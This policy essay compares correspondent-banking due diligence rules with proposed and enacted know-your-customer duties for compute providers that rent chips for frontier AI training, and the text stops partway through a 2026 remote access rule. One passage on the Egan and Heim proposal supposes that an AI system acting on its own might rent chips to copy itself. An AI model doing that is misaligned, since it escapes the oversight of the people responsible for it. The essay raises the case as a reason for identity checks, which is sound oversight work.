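# Lessons from correspondent banking due diligence for compute providers overseeing frontier AI training

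## Correspondent banking and rented compute

In correspondent banking, one bank (the correspondent) holds an account for another (the respondent) and makes payments on its behalf. Most payments between countries are made this way. The correspondent therefore moves money for the respondent's customers, whom it has never met, and governments have made it partly responsible for what those customers do.

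Companies that rent out AI chips, called compute providers, are now in a similar position. A provider may rent thousands of chips to a firm that passes them on to an indirect customer, who could be using them to train an AI model that the provider would never knowingly have hosted. Governments have begun to ask providers to look into these indirect customers. Banks have faced requests of this kind for decades, so their record is some evidence of what such requests can achieve. The question is whether a provider can detect or deter a dangerous training run by an indirect customer, and how much the attempt burdens everyone else who rents chips.

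### One payment, three banks and a supplier

Take an importer in a small town who owes $40,000 to a machine-parts supplier in Ohio. The importer banks with a small local bank. The local bank has no account in the United States, but it keeps dollars with a larger regional bank, which in turn keeps dollars with a bank in New York. CPMI's *Correspondent banking* (2016), a report by a committee of central banks, lays out the bookkeeping for chains like this one. The payment runs roughly as follows:

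1. The importer tells the local bank to pay, and the local bank deducts the money from the importer's account.
2. The local bank sends a payment message to the regional bank, which deducts $40,000 from the dollar account that the local bank holds there.
3. The regional bank sends a message to the New York bank, which deducts $40,000 from the regional bank's account. The regional bank keeps a copy of that account in its own books (a "mirror account") to track its balance.
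4. The New York bank passes the sum to the supplier's bank, either by crediting an account which that bank holds with it or through a payment system to which both belong. The supplier's bank credits the supplier.

Only messages cross the border. Each step changes a balance between two parties who have a contract with each other. No contract covers more than one link in the chain, so the New York bank has no agreement with the importer or the local bank.

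Each bank along this chain knows less about the importer than the one before it. The local bank has the importer's registration papers and years of account history, and its manager may have visited the warehouse. The regional bank knows the local bank and sees the payments it sends. The New York bank knows the regional bank, but all it has on the importer is a name in a message, next to the supplier's name and an amount.

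The local bank typed that name. Software can reject a message that leaves a required field blank, but CPMI points out that judging whether the contents are accurate is a completely different exercise, especially for a bank in the middle of the chain. Some entries are obviously useless. The Basel Committee's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), guidance from an international group of bank supervisors, gives the example of a field that reads "one of my customers".

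Until 2009, intermediary banks did not reliably receive even the customer's name for one common type of payment. The sending bank could give the customer's details directly to the receiving bank and settle the money separately through the intermediaries, using a message format designed for transfers between banks. The intermediaries could not screen such a payment properly and might not realise it was for a customer. A new format introduced in 2009 made the customer's details compulsory. Banks have since replaced that whole family of formats with ISO 20022, according to *Correspondent Banking AML*, a guide by the compliance vendor Sanction Scanner. CPMI said that with the old formats, an intermediary had almost no way to tell from the message if a bank set out to deceive, and this probably holds for ISO 20022 too.

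The importer's payment went through a nested account, which is a correspondent account used by other banks that are customers of the respondent but have no relationship with the correspondent. If the importer had banked directly with the regional bank, the account in New York would have been an ordinary correspondent account. The Basel Committee calls nesting an integral and generally legitimate part of correspondent banking, since it is one way for a small bank to reach the international system.

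A payable-through account works differently, because the respondent's customers operate it themselves. FFIEC's *Payable Through Accounts*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes how a foreign bank usually gives its customers chequebooks that draw on the foreign bank's account at a US bank. Several hundred or several thousand people can share one account, and a holder's share can be divided into further sub-accounts. Our importer would then write cheques on a New York bank that had never opened an account for him. The manual notes that some US banks asked only for a copy of each person's signature card.

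The FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, says in its *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) that large international banks typically act as correspondents for thousands of other banks. Having so many respondents makes all of this harder. The same guidance says that correspondents need not vet each of their respondents' customers, which many banks had been unsure about. A customer who works through several companies or several banks also shows each correspondent only part of its business.

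### One block of chips

A block of 16,000 AI chips passes through several companies before a customer can use it. A chip maker such as Nvidia designs the chips and has a factory produce them. A server seller builds them into machines. A cloud company buys the machines and installs them in a data centre, which it may own or rent from a landlord who supplies the building, power and cooling. The cloud company wires the machines together so they can work on one task, then rents them out.

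A compute provider may rent its chips directly to the AI developer that will use them. It may also rent them to a reseller, who sells the computing time to others in smaller or larger portions, or to a lessee, who takes the whole block of chips for a year or two and lets another firm use it. The developer at the end of the chain logs in over the internet, possibly from another continent.

As in correspondent banking, each party has contracts only with the parties it deals with directly. The cloud company has contracts with the server seller, the landlord and the lessee, while the developer's contract is with the lessee. Unless the lessee mentions the developer, the developer will not appear in the cloud company's own paperwork.

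Control of the machines is more complicated. The landlord can cut the power and lock the doors but cannot log in. The cloud company can normally suspend a customer's access, and any further control depends on what it rented out. If its own software assigns jobs to chips, it has considerable day-to-day control. If it rented out bare machines, the lessee installs the operating system and issues the passwords, which leaves the cloud company in a position close to the landlord's. In either case, the developer chooses what the chips compute.

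*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest treatment of compute providers as regulatory intermediaries. It found that providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how their hardware runs. They cannot learn finer details, such as which data a customer trains on, without access to the customer's code and data.

The types of bank account have rough counterparts in rented compute. A cloud company that rents from another and serves its own resellers is like the regional bank with nested customers. A lessee who gives outsiders their own logins has created something like a payable-through account, because the outsiders operate the provider's machines directly even though the provider did not sign them up. The analogy fails in one respect, because a rented chip can run without any field that names its user, while a payment message must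 name a payee for the money to be delivered.

The biggest AI developers are mostly not hidden in this way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' hardware. These relationships are public and very large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But the market already has the kind of intermediary that a longer chain would need, since Google both rents out chips and rents capacity from SpaceX.

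### How big a training run is

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training material. This produces a file, and running the model, which engineers call inference, means loading that file and having it answer questions or carry out tasks. The same chips can do both, but training a given version happens once, over weeks or months, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

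Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication of two numbers. The total is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts use as a standard for comparison, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision long usual in training. If a run achieves 40% of that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s and more than nine months on 10,000. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If one run could use all of it, 10^26 FLOP would take less than two days.

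*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) notes that a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than anyone had used at the time. By mid-2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and there are probably larger runs by now, though developers seldom publish totals. OpenAI's president said the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026).

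A frontier training run, which trains a model among the most capable of its time, occupies at least thousands of chips, and the largest runs occupy a hundred thousand or more. But size is an imperfect proxy for capability. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a disclosure from Anthropic that most of its recent frontier models took no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less, even counting the further training after the main run. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more. Even so, some models near the frontier evidently needed a fifth of Grok 4's computation or less. backslashN took this as bad news for any scheme that relies on monitoring large clusters, which seems right.

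A large rental does not imply a large training run, either. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and inference, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the chips spend much of the training run generating answers. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nearly all users of the rest have nothing to do with frontier training.

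### Why ask the middleman?

Governments turn to intermediaries because there are few of them and they already keep records. Heim and colleagues argue that one compute provider typically serves many AI firms and can identify the few that matter from how much compute each uses. They also argue that developers have growing reasons to obscure what they report to regulators. Heim and colleagues take banks as a model, and add that far fewer companies can host a frontier training run than can offer bank accounts.

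Here are the two chains side by side.

| | Correspondent banking | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Correspondent bank | Compute provider |
| Customer | Respondent bank | Reseller, lessee or second cloud company |
| Hidden customer | A customer of the respondent, or of a bank nested behind it | The developer who uses the chips |
| Unit of service | One payment | A number of chips for a period of time |
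| Record left behind | Account entries, and a message that names payer and payee | Bills, chip types and hours, volume of network traffic; no user's name unless somebody asks for it |

To detect a dangerous run, a provider has to learn from records like these, or by questioning its customer, that an indirect customer is doing something it should not. The run may be dangerous because of who the developer is, such as a company under sanctions, or because of what the model will be able to do. A provider has longer to notice a problem than a bank does, because a payment goes through in moments and a frontier run stays on the same machines for weeks. But a bank can sometimes freeze money after the fact, while a finished model is a file that its owner can copy and take elsewhere when the lease ends.

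Deterrence could work with hardly any detection. A developer might give up on the plan because it expects to lose access halfway through, or a reseller might turn the developer away for fear of a fine or of losing its own supplier. But oversight might neither deter nor detect the developer, which could find a less careful provider while the paperwork falls on the small firms and university groups that rent chips for ordinary reasons.

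## What a correspondent bank must learn about its customer's customers

Before 2001, American banks had no detailed legal duty to investigate who was using a correspondent account. They had to run anti-money-laundering programmes and file suspicious activity reports, which are confidential reports to the authorities about conduct a bank cannot explain. Most of them treated a foreign bank's licence as enough proof of good standing to give it an account.

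That changed after a Russian money-laundering scandal at the Bank of New York, which prompted a Senate inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lax Oversight of Banks Aids Money Laundering*. Senator Carl Levin's staff spent a year surveying 20 banks, subpoenaing documents from 19 and writing ten detailed case histories, which they published in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Report on Correspondent Banking* (2001).

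Hanover Bank held a licence from Antigua but operated mainly from its owner's home in Ireland, with no regular paid staff. It reached the dollar system through a bank in Jersey, which had an account at Harris Bank International in New York. Irish regulators did not know that Hanover had any connection with Ireland, and Antiguan regulators never went there to inspect it. Harris Bank, which dealt with Hanover only through the Jersey bank, was unlikely to know more than the regulators unless it asked.

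Correspondent banks rarely asked about their respondents' customers. The investigators found that US banks were almost always unaware of accounts nested behind their respondents, and several were surprised to learn they had been handling transfers for banks they had never heard of. One bank had discovered by chance that a foreign bank it would have turned away was using another respondent's account. *U.S. banks accused of ignoring drug, bribery money* (International Information Programs, 2001), which reprints a press release from Levin, describes how American International Bank in Antigua gave several shell banks, including one set up by convicted American felons, access to its US accounts this way.

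The staff found these cases by starting from criminal indictments, so the case histories don't show how common the abuse was. They are better evidence of how it worked and what banks chose to check. US banks usually looked into a foreign bank's management, finances and reputation when they lent it money, but usually not when they only moved money for a fee. They were careful about whether they would be repaid, and most of the high-risk foreign banks never asked for a loan, so those banks usually avoided this scrutiny.

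Levin (2001), in *Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, told a hearing that criminals could use a foreign bank's account to do indirectly what they could not readily do directly. His staff wanted Congress to ban accounts for shell banks, require closer checks on other risky banks, and make US banks identify the banks that used each respondent's account.

### Three sections of the PATRIOT Act

Congress adopted much of this in the USA PATRIOT Act, the security law passed in October 2001 after the September 11 attacks.

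Section 313 bars US banks from holding accounts for foreign shell banks, which have no physical presence in any country and no tie to a regulated bank that has one. A US bank must also take reasonable steps to make sure that no respondent lets a shell bank use its account. Under the Treasury's rules, a bank can meet this duty by collecting a signed certificate from each respondent every three years. It can rely on the respondent's statement unless it has reason to suspect that the certificate is wrong, in which case it must check.

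Section 312 deals with foreign banks more generally. For every foreign correspondent account, it requires the US bank to have procedures that could reasonably be expected to detect and report money laundering. How much scrutiny the bank applies depends on the respondent's business and markets, the expected use of the account, the supervision in the respondent's home country and the respondent's record.

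Stricter duties apply to some respondents. Most of these hold an offshore licence, which bars a bank from doing business with residents of the country that issued it or in that country's currency. Others hold a licence from a country that the FATF has listed as uncooperative or that the Treasury has singled out. For these respondents, the US bank must:

- find out who owns the respondent, unless its shares trade publicly;
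- watch the account more closely;
- find out whether the respondent keeps accounts for other foreign banks and, if so, which ones.

The Treasury softened the last of these. Its rule requires a correspondent bank to take reasonable steps to assess the risk from nested banks, and to obtain their names only "as appropriate".

Levin's staff had recommended that US banks identify the nested banks behind all kinds of respondents. Congress required this only for the riskiest group, and US banks mostly do not have to identify the nested banks' own customers. The main exception is the payable-through account, where a US bank may have to learn who can direct transactions and whose money is in the account.

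Section 319(b) gives the US government a way to identify a foreign bank's customers when it needs to. Each US correspondent must record who owns its foreign respondents and who in the United States can accept legal papers for them. The Treasury or the Attorney General can then subpoena a foreign bank for records of its US account, including records it keeps abroad. If the foreign bank neither complies nor contests the subpoena in court, the government notifies the US bank, which has ten business days to end the relationship. In January 2021 Congress extended these subpoenas to any account at the foreign bank, if the records concern certain kinds of investigation.

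A correspondent can play its part in this without knowing a single customer behind the account. The government asks the question and the foreign bank has the file. The correspondent contributes the threat of closure. That threat was serious for the banks in the Senate inquiry, all of which told the staff that they could not function without correspondents. (A separate power, section 311, lets the Treasury cut a foreign bank off from US correspondent accounts altogether.)

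### FATF Recommendation 13

The international counterpart of these rules is the FATF's Recommendation 13. Governments have to write it into national law before it binds any bank. CFATF, the FATF's sister body for the Caribbean, reproduces the text. A correspondent starts with the checks it would make on any customer: who the customer is, what it wants the account for, and who its beneficial owner is, meaning the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. For a respondent in another country it must do five more things, which the FATF explains in its 2016 guidance:

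1. **Understand the respondent's business and reputation.** The correspondent uses public information to judge the respondent's reputation and how well its home country supervises it, including whether it has faced a money-laundering investigation. It should also know what kinds of customer will use the account and roughly how much money they will move.
2. **Assess the respondent's controls.** This means reviewing its systems for preventing money laundering and confirming that somebody independent audits them. For a riskier respondent, the correspondent might interview compliance officers or visit.
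3. **Get approval from senior management** before opening the account.
4. **Settle which bank is responsible for what.** The FATF suggests a written agreement. It can state whether third parties may use the account, limit the types and volume of transactions, and set terms for answering questions.
5. **Apply a stricter rule to payable-through accounts.** The correspondent must be satisfied that the respondent has done due diligence on the customers who can use the account directly, and that it can hand over the information on request.

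Recommendation 13 also bans accounts for shell banks, and correspondents must satisfy themselves that their respondents do not let shell banks in.

The fifth item goes furthest towards the end user. FATF guidance adds that the correspondent should have procedures to identify the ultimate user of a payable-through account. It asks for no such procedures for ordinary nested accounts. The difference makes sense because the respondent handles every payment instruction from a nested account before it reaches the correspondent, while a customer with a chequebook can draw on a payable-through account without anyone's approval.

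If governments copied the banking rules faithfully, the stricter rule would also cover indirect customers of compute providers who have their own logins.

### Does a bank have to know its customer's customer?

Banks were unsure whether they had to vet their respondents' customers, a practice called "know your customer's customer", or KYCC. The FATF said in June 2015 that its standards did not require this. Banks welcomed the statement and asked for more detail, so the 2016 guidance repeated that there was "no expectation, intention or requirement" for banks to carry out such checks.

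The Basel Committee takes a similar position in its 2026 guidelines, where correspondents are "not generally" required to conduct due diligence on a respondent's customers. They also need not duplicate the customer data that a respondent already holds. A correspondent should make each respondent disclose whether other banks use its account, but it does not need a list of those banks.

There are good practical reasons not to require full KYCC. A correspondent with a thousand respondents, each with a hundred thousand customers, would need files on a hundred million customers it doesn't deal with directly, compiled from documents the respondents had already collected. The respondents would still know those customers better, and the duplicate work would probably lead to higher fees or lost service for the customers.

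But the FATF also expects correspondents to monitor the account and ask about transactions that stand out. Asking about a transaction usually involves asking about a customer, at least in part, so the two parts of the guidance are harder to separate than the FATF suggests.

### Asking about one payment

Suppose that the importer from the earlier example normally sends about $40,000 to Ohio every few months. One week he sends $900,000 to a company in a third country that has never appeared in the account before. The procedure for dealing with this is called a request for information, and it would go roughly like this:

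1. The New York bank's monitoring system flags the payment. An analyst looks at what the bank already knows, which may be enough to explain it.
2. If it is not, the New York bank sends the regional bank a request about that particular payment. By this time the payment has normally gone through.
3. The regional bank has no direct relationship with the importer, so it asks the local bank and passes on the answer.
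4. The New York bank either accepts the explanation or files a suspicious activity report. It also reviews its controls to see whether they would detect similar payments.

For the second step, the FATF suggests asking the respondent how long it has known the customer and whether it considers him high-risk. It also suggests asking who the beneficial owners of his company are, where the money came from, what his relationship is with the company he paid, and what he was buying. The correspondent does not need to ask all of these questions, or any questions about the thousands of customers whose payments look normal.

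The respondent should answer promptly and in the detail requested. If it does not, the correspondent may conclude that the respondent cannot manage its risks, and may file a suspicious activity report and reassess the whole relationship. The correspondent also considers past failures to answer when deciding how closely to monitor an account.

The correspondent can next take gradual steps, such as refusing particular transactions or no longer offering certain services. The Basel Committee also suggests considering real-time monitoring, testing a sample of payments and visiting the respondent before ending the relationship. Senior managers at the correspondent should tell the respondent what it has to fix. If the correspondent still cannot manage the risk, the FATF requires it to end the relationship, although it should consider giving notice so that the respondent can find another bank.

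Notice is fair to an honest respondent, but it also gives a dishonest one time to move its business. This would matter more for compute. A provider that sent a question in the first week of a two-month training run could get an answer while the run was still going, which is better than banks usually do. But if it then worked through every step above and gave a month's notice, the run might well finish before the notice expired.

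The procedure has other limits. It starts only if something looks unusual, so the correspondent may never ask about a customer who keeps to an ordinary pattern. Privacy law in the respondent's country may prevent it from answering. Even a prompt, complete answer can be false. The correspondent learns whether the respondent has a file on the customer and will share it, but usually cannot independently verify what the file contains.

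### Why banks believed in KYCC anyway

Uncertainty over "know your customer's customer" (KYCC) was one of the main reasons banks gave for cutting back correspondent relationships, according to a report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) partly blamed the term itself for the confusion. The rules seem to deserve more of the blame, because banks had several sensible reasons to think they would be held responsible for their customers' customers.

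Sanctions law was probably the most important of these. A correspondent must not move money for a person on a sanctions list, even if that person banks with somebody else, and US law can penalise a bank that did not know it was doing so. For sanctions purposes, correspondents therefore have to screen the names of people who are not their customers. Compliance departments probably did not keep that duty separate from the milder one for money laundering.

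The request for information also looks a lot like KYCC in practice. A correspondent that asks about the owners, source of funds and business partners of a respondent's customer gets much of the information it would collect from its own customers. The FATF distinguishes the two because the correspondent asks about a specific transaction and does not have to ask about every customer. That distinction is real, but a correspondent whose system flags the same customer every month will still build up a file on that customer.

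The FATF's guidance does not bind the national supervisors who judge a bank afterwards, and the FATF itself said that supervisors needed to be clear about how they assessed banks. An examiner who already knows that a payment financed a crime may well think the correspondent should have asked more questions. According to the BIS report, banks became more sensitive to these risks because they wanted to avoid penalties and damage to their reputations. The respondents they cut back on included those whose customers they could not learn enough about.

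The banks misread the standard, but they may have judged their incentives correctly. A bank that does too little can face a large fine, whereas the consequences of doing too much are added expense and some lost customers. A statement from the FATF could not change these incentives on its own. The guidance also did not settle the matter for the industry. The IIF (2017), which represents large financial firms, joined bank associations in a letter supporting the Basel Committee's efforts to clarify what regulators expected.

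Correspondents will also soon see more information, because FATF's revised Recommendation 16 will increase what must accompany cross-border payments. FATF (2026) opened a consultation in June on guidance for the revision. The added information should make unusual payments easier to spot, and it may make it harder for a correspondent to claim ignorance.

### The Wolfsberg questions

Banks needed a routine way to do all this, and large international banks developed one through an association called the Wolfsberg Group. The Wolfsberg Group's *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking 2022* (2022) treats nested banks as part of enhanced due diligence, the closer look that a correspondent takes at riskier respondents. The correspondent should take reasonable steps to find out:

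- what types of institution use the respondent's account, and for which services;
- how large that business is, and where the nested institutions and their customers are;
- whether there are known problems with the respondent or with the nested institutions' customers;
- how thoroughly the respondent examines the nested institutions' own controls;
- whether the respondent makes sure that payment messages show who is involved.

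Nearly all of these questions concern procedures and groups of customers. A correspondent could answer them all without learning the name of the importer or even of his local bank.

The group's Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire turns this into a standard form, which a respondent fills in once and can give to all of its correspondents. Most of the questions need only a yes or a no, such as whether the bank offers correspondent accounts to domestic banks or to foreign ones, whether it lets those banks serve further banks, whether it has procedures to identify such relationships, and whether it offers payable-through accounts. Senior managers from correspondent banking and compliance sign the completed form.

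Asking about nested banks on a form is a clear improvement on 2001, when most correspondents did not ask at all, but a bank can easily lie in its answers. American International Bank could have ticked "no" in every box about nested banks, and its correspondents could not have detected the lie from the form alone.

The guidance allows, up to a point, for the possibility that what a respondent bank reports about itself is incomplete or wrong. The Basel Committee calls an industry questionnaire a starting point and warns banks not to treat due diligence as a "paper-gathering exercise". The FATF wants correspondents to be able to detect undisclosed nested relationships, in which other banks gain access to the correspondent's services through the respondent. The Wolfsberg Group tells banks to compare what a respondent said about its controls with how those controls work in practice. Warning signs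 include unexplained changes in volume, incomplete payment messages and poor answers to requests for information.

The form is useful even when a respondent answers it falsely. Before the form existed, a respondent that served shell banks could say that nobody had asked. If its managers have signed a denial and the truth comes out, the correspondent has a simple reason to close the account, and prosecutors may have evidence of intent. That risk probably deters respondents with a legitimate business to lose more than it deters those set up to launder money.

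### Checking the intermediary

A correspondent bank must therefore check the respondent bank's controls and keep the right to ask about that bank's customers, but it doesn't have to identify every one of them. This costs far less than KYCC ("know your customer's customer") and leaves most of the customers' private information with the bank they chose.

A correspondent can rely on a respondent's customer checks only if the respondent has records to support them. A respondent is normally a licensed bank, with its own legal duty to identify its customers and a supervisor who can inspect its files, so it should have a file on the importer when the New York bank asks. Shell banks lacked this kind of supervision. Nobody was supervising Hanover Bank in any useful sense, so its licence gave a correspondent very little assurance.

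A firm that resells computing time usually has no comparable licence or examiner, and it may know little more about a developer than a company name and a billing address. A compute provider with a right to ask about a reseller's customers could therefore get an honest but unhelpful answer. Governments could fix this by requiring resellers to identify their customers. Providers could also achieve some of this by contract, much as the FATF suggests for banks. The lease would state whether outsiders may use the chips, require the lessee to identify them and keep records, and let the provider suspend access if the lessee refused to answer.

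## What compute providers have been asked to learn about theirs

In 2023 an American cloud company could rent out thousands of AI chips without verifying the customer's identity. Export law restricted shipments of those chips to China but did not stop a Chinese company from logging in to the same chips outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had decided in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over the internet fell outside its rules. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

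Researchers, the Commerce Department and Congress have since proposed several ways to close the gap. The proposals differ in whom a provider must check, whether its duty extends beyond its own customers, and who receives the information.

To compare them, suppose that an American cloud company keeps the block of 16,000 chips from the earlier example in a data centre in Norway. It leases the whole block to a firm in Dublin, which gives logins to a developer whose parent company is headquartered in Shenzhen.

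### KYC for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) takes its idea directly from banks. It proposes that the US government require compute providers to verify the identity of any customer whose total computing operations pass a threshold. A provider can work out that total from its bills because it charges by the chip-hour. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

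Above the threshold, a provider would check who the customer was, keep records and look for signs of fraud. It would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government, and the government could require it to refuse them service.

Banks have no such threshold and identify every customer, including one with $50 in a savings account, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme would not affect most people who rent computing power. A bank also has to judge for itself what is suspicious enough to report. Under the proposal, the government would describe the customers it wants to hear about and the provider would look for matches. That should produce fewer pointless reports, but it would miss anyone the government had not thought of.

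Egan and Heim define a compute provider as an entity that gives access to computing power. Read literally, this definition includes the Dublin firm, which would then have to identify the developer, much as a respondent bank identifies its own customers. But the Dublin firm is outside American jurisdiction, so the proposal depends on other governments adopting similar standards, which Egan and Heim considered essential in the long run.

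They opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American cloud services, which a bill in Congress had proposed in July 2023. They argued that nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, while a provider can cut off access to a rented one at any time and can see how much compute each customer uses. They also argued that a ban would send Chinese developers to other suppliers or encourage China to concentrate on building its own. They preferred to restrict access to large amounts of compute for companies on the Entity List, the US list of parties that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence.

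A footnote in the proposal gives another reason for identity checks, one that bankers did not have to consider in 2001. An AI system acting on its own might try to rent chips, perhaps to copy itself, and a provider that deals only with verified legal entities would turn it away.

### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues widened the proposal the following year. They gave compute providers four roles:

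- **Securing:** protecting a customer's model and data from thieves, and large AI services from attack.
- **Record keeping:** storing basic facts about who used how much compute, so that investigators can connect a model to a real company afterwards.
- **Verifying:** confirming the customer's identity and checking some of what it says about its work, such as whether it should have reported a training run.
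- **Enforcing:** limiting or ending access for customers who break the rules.

They treat reporting to the authorities as a separate matter, for legislators to decide.

Correspondent banks already do versions of the last three. Verification could go further with compute, because the work runs on machines in the provider's own data centre, whereas a correspondent bank has only a message about a transaction that takes place elsewhere.

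The roles are harder to apply to indirect customers because they may fall to different companies. Heim and colleagues focus on companies that own and operate data centres. In the Norwegian case, the American cloud company can measure what the chips are doing but may not know the developer's name, while the Dublin firm, which owns no chips, has the name. Somebody has to match the name to the measurements, and the four roles alone do not settle who that is.

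Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape oversight by using its own data centres and failing to count itself as a customer. Banking has little experience of this problem because correspondents and respondents are normally separate firms.

### The January 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department came closest to writing a correspondent banking rule for compute in January 2024, when it proposed a regulation for American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing power on which customers run their own software. President Trump's executive order of January 2021 had called for part of the regulation, mainly to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had called for the part about AI.

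Each company would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers. It would have had to collect a customer's name, address, contact details, means of payment and internet addresses, and find out who owned a corporate customer. The proposal set no minimum rental size, so even a foreigner renting one small server for a website would have had to provide identification.

It then dealt with foreign resellers, defined as foreign persons who open an account in order to supply the service to somebody else. For each one, the American provider would have had to:

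- make sure that the reseller had its own written identification programme;
- obtain a copy, and give it to Commerce within ten days of a request;
- move to close the account if the reseller had no working programme or made no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, and end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller did not fix the problem.

This is very close to what the FATF expects of correspondent banks. The provider checks the reseller's procedures and can leave checks on individual customers to the reseller. It also corrects the weakness that makes a reseller less reliable than a respondent bank, because a reseller would have had to keep files on its customers or lose its supplier.

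Large training runs would have faced stricter reporting requirements. A provider would have had to report to Commerce any transaction with a foreign person that could result in a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Executive Order 14110 had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. If the foreign person was a reseller's customer, the reseller would have had to report the run to the provider, and the provider would have had to forward the report to Commerce.

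In the Norwegian case, the Dublin firm would have kept the identity papers of all its customers and sent the American company nothing about most of them. It would have sent the developer's name only when the developer began a run of the required size. Passing on names for only the few customers who matter most is a better design than anything the bank rules offer for ordinary nested accounts.

However, it had the usual weakness of relying on the reseller's honesty. The Dublin firm would have written the report, and a dishonest reseller could choose not to write one. The American company might notice thousands of chips running for weeks without a matching report, but its duty depended on what it knew.

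The scheme also did not cover American developers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to domestic customers who trained frontier models, since a model can be dangerous wherever its developer lives.

The Biden administration did not finish the rule. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on which the training-run reports depended. His own order of 2021 remained in force, so Commerce still had authority for the identification programmes and the reseller duties, but it does not appear to have used that authority.

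### Controls on who gets the chips

Export controls gave Commerce another way to influence providers. A provider that wants to install advanced American chips in a foreign data centre may need a licence, and Commerce can attach conditions to it.

Regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued before the remote access rule already required a licence to ship advanced chips to a company outside China if its ultimate parent was headquartered there. The regulations give the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider operating abroad. But the requirement applied to whoever received the hardware, so a Norwegian data centre with Norwegian owners could buy the chips and rent them to the same Chinese company.

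Commerce narrowed this gap a little in May 2025 with guidance on chips used to train AI models. The guidance warned that exporting chips to a provider could require a licence if the exporter knew that the provider would use them to train models for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered providers that already had the chips. A provider could therefore be responsible for a customer's training run, but only if it knew both who the customer was and what the model was for, and a developer with a military contract has a strong incentive to misstate that purpose.

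The guidance came with advice on warning signs, and lawyers began to describe due diligence as part of a bargain. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) presents it as what the government expects from data centres in exchange for controlled technology. Correspondent banks similarly offer respondent banks access to dollars in exchange for maintaining controls.

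The Commerce Department's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) created a way to approve foreign data centres in advance, so that they could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Because officials examine the compute provider before approving it, the approval is the nearest American equivalent to a bank licence. A chip supplier can rely on it to some extent, as a correspondent bank does when a competent supervisor has inspected a respondent bank.

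The other measure deals with end users directly. In January 2026 Commerce set conditions for licensing exports of certain AI chips to China. According to the Federal Register (2026), the company receiving the chips must use rigorous KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. The licence applicant must also list the remote end users who are in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight places including China, Russia and Iran. The applicant is normally the seller, so it has to give the government the names of its customer's customers. This is KYCC, and it is much more than the FATF requires for nested accounts. The list is feasible because it covers one buyer and a limited group of users. A cloud company with resellers in forty countries would find it much harder to keep such a list up to date.

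Congress meanwhile considered giving the Commerce Department direct power over compute rental. The Remote Access Security Act would allow export controls on remote access over a network. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, which lapsed, and another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The second version went to the Senate, where it still seems to be waiting.

### The remote access rule

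On 19 November 2026 a new rule took effect without that power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, and BIS here is the Bureau, not the Bank for International Settlements.) The Treasury also administers the sanctions and anti-money-laundering rules that bind American banks, so it has decades of experience with such duties.

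The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately while the agency collects comments. Its main provision for compute providers is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24.

**What needs a licence.** The rule covers exporting advanced chips, re-exporting them from one foreign country to another, and transferring them within a foreign country. Any of these needs a licence if the party doing it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that will give significant computing power to certain companies. Commerce still regulates the movement of chips rather than their rental, but the rental is why a particular movement needs a licence. This is probably why Commerce could act without the Remote Access Security Act. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the old position on cloud computing without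 completely overturning it.

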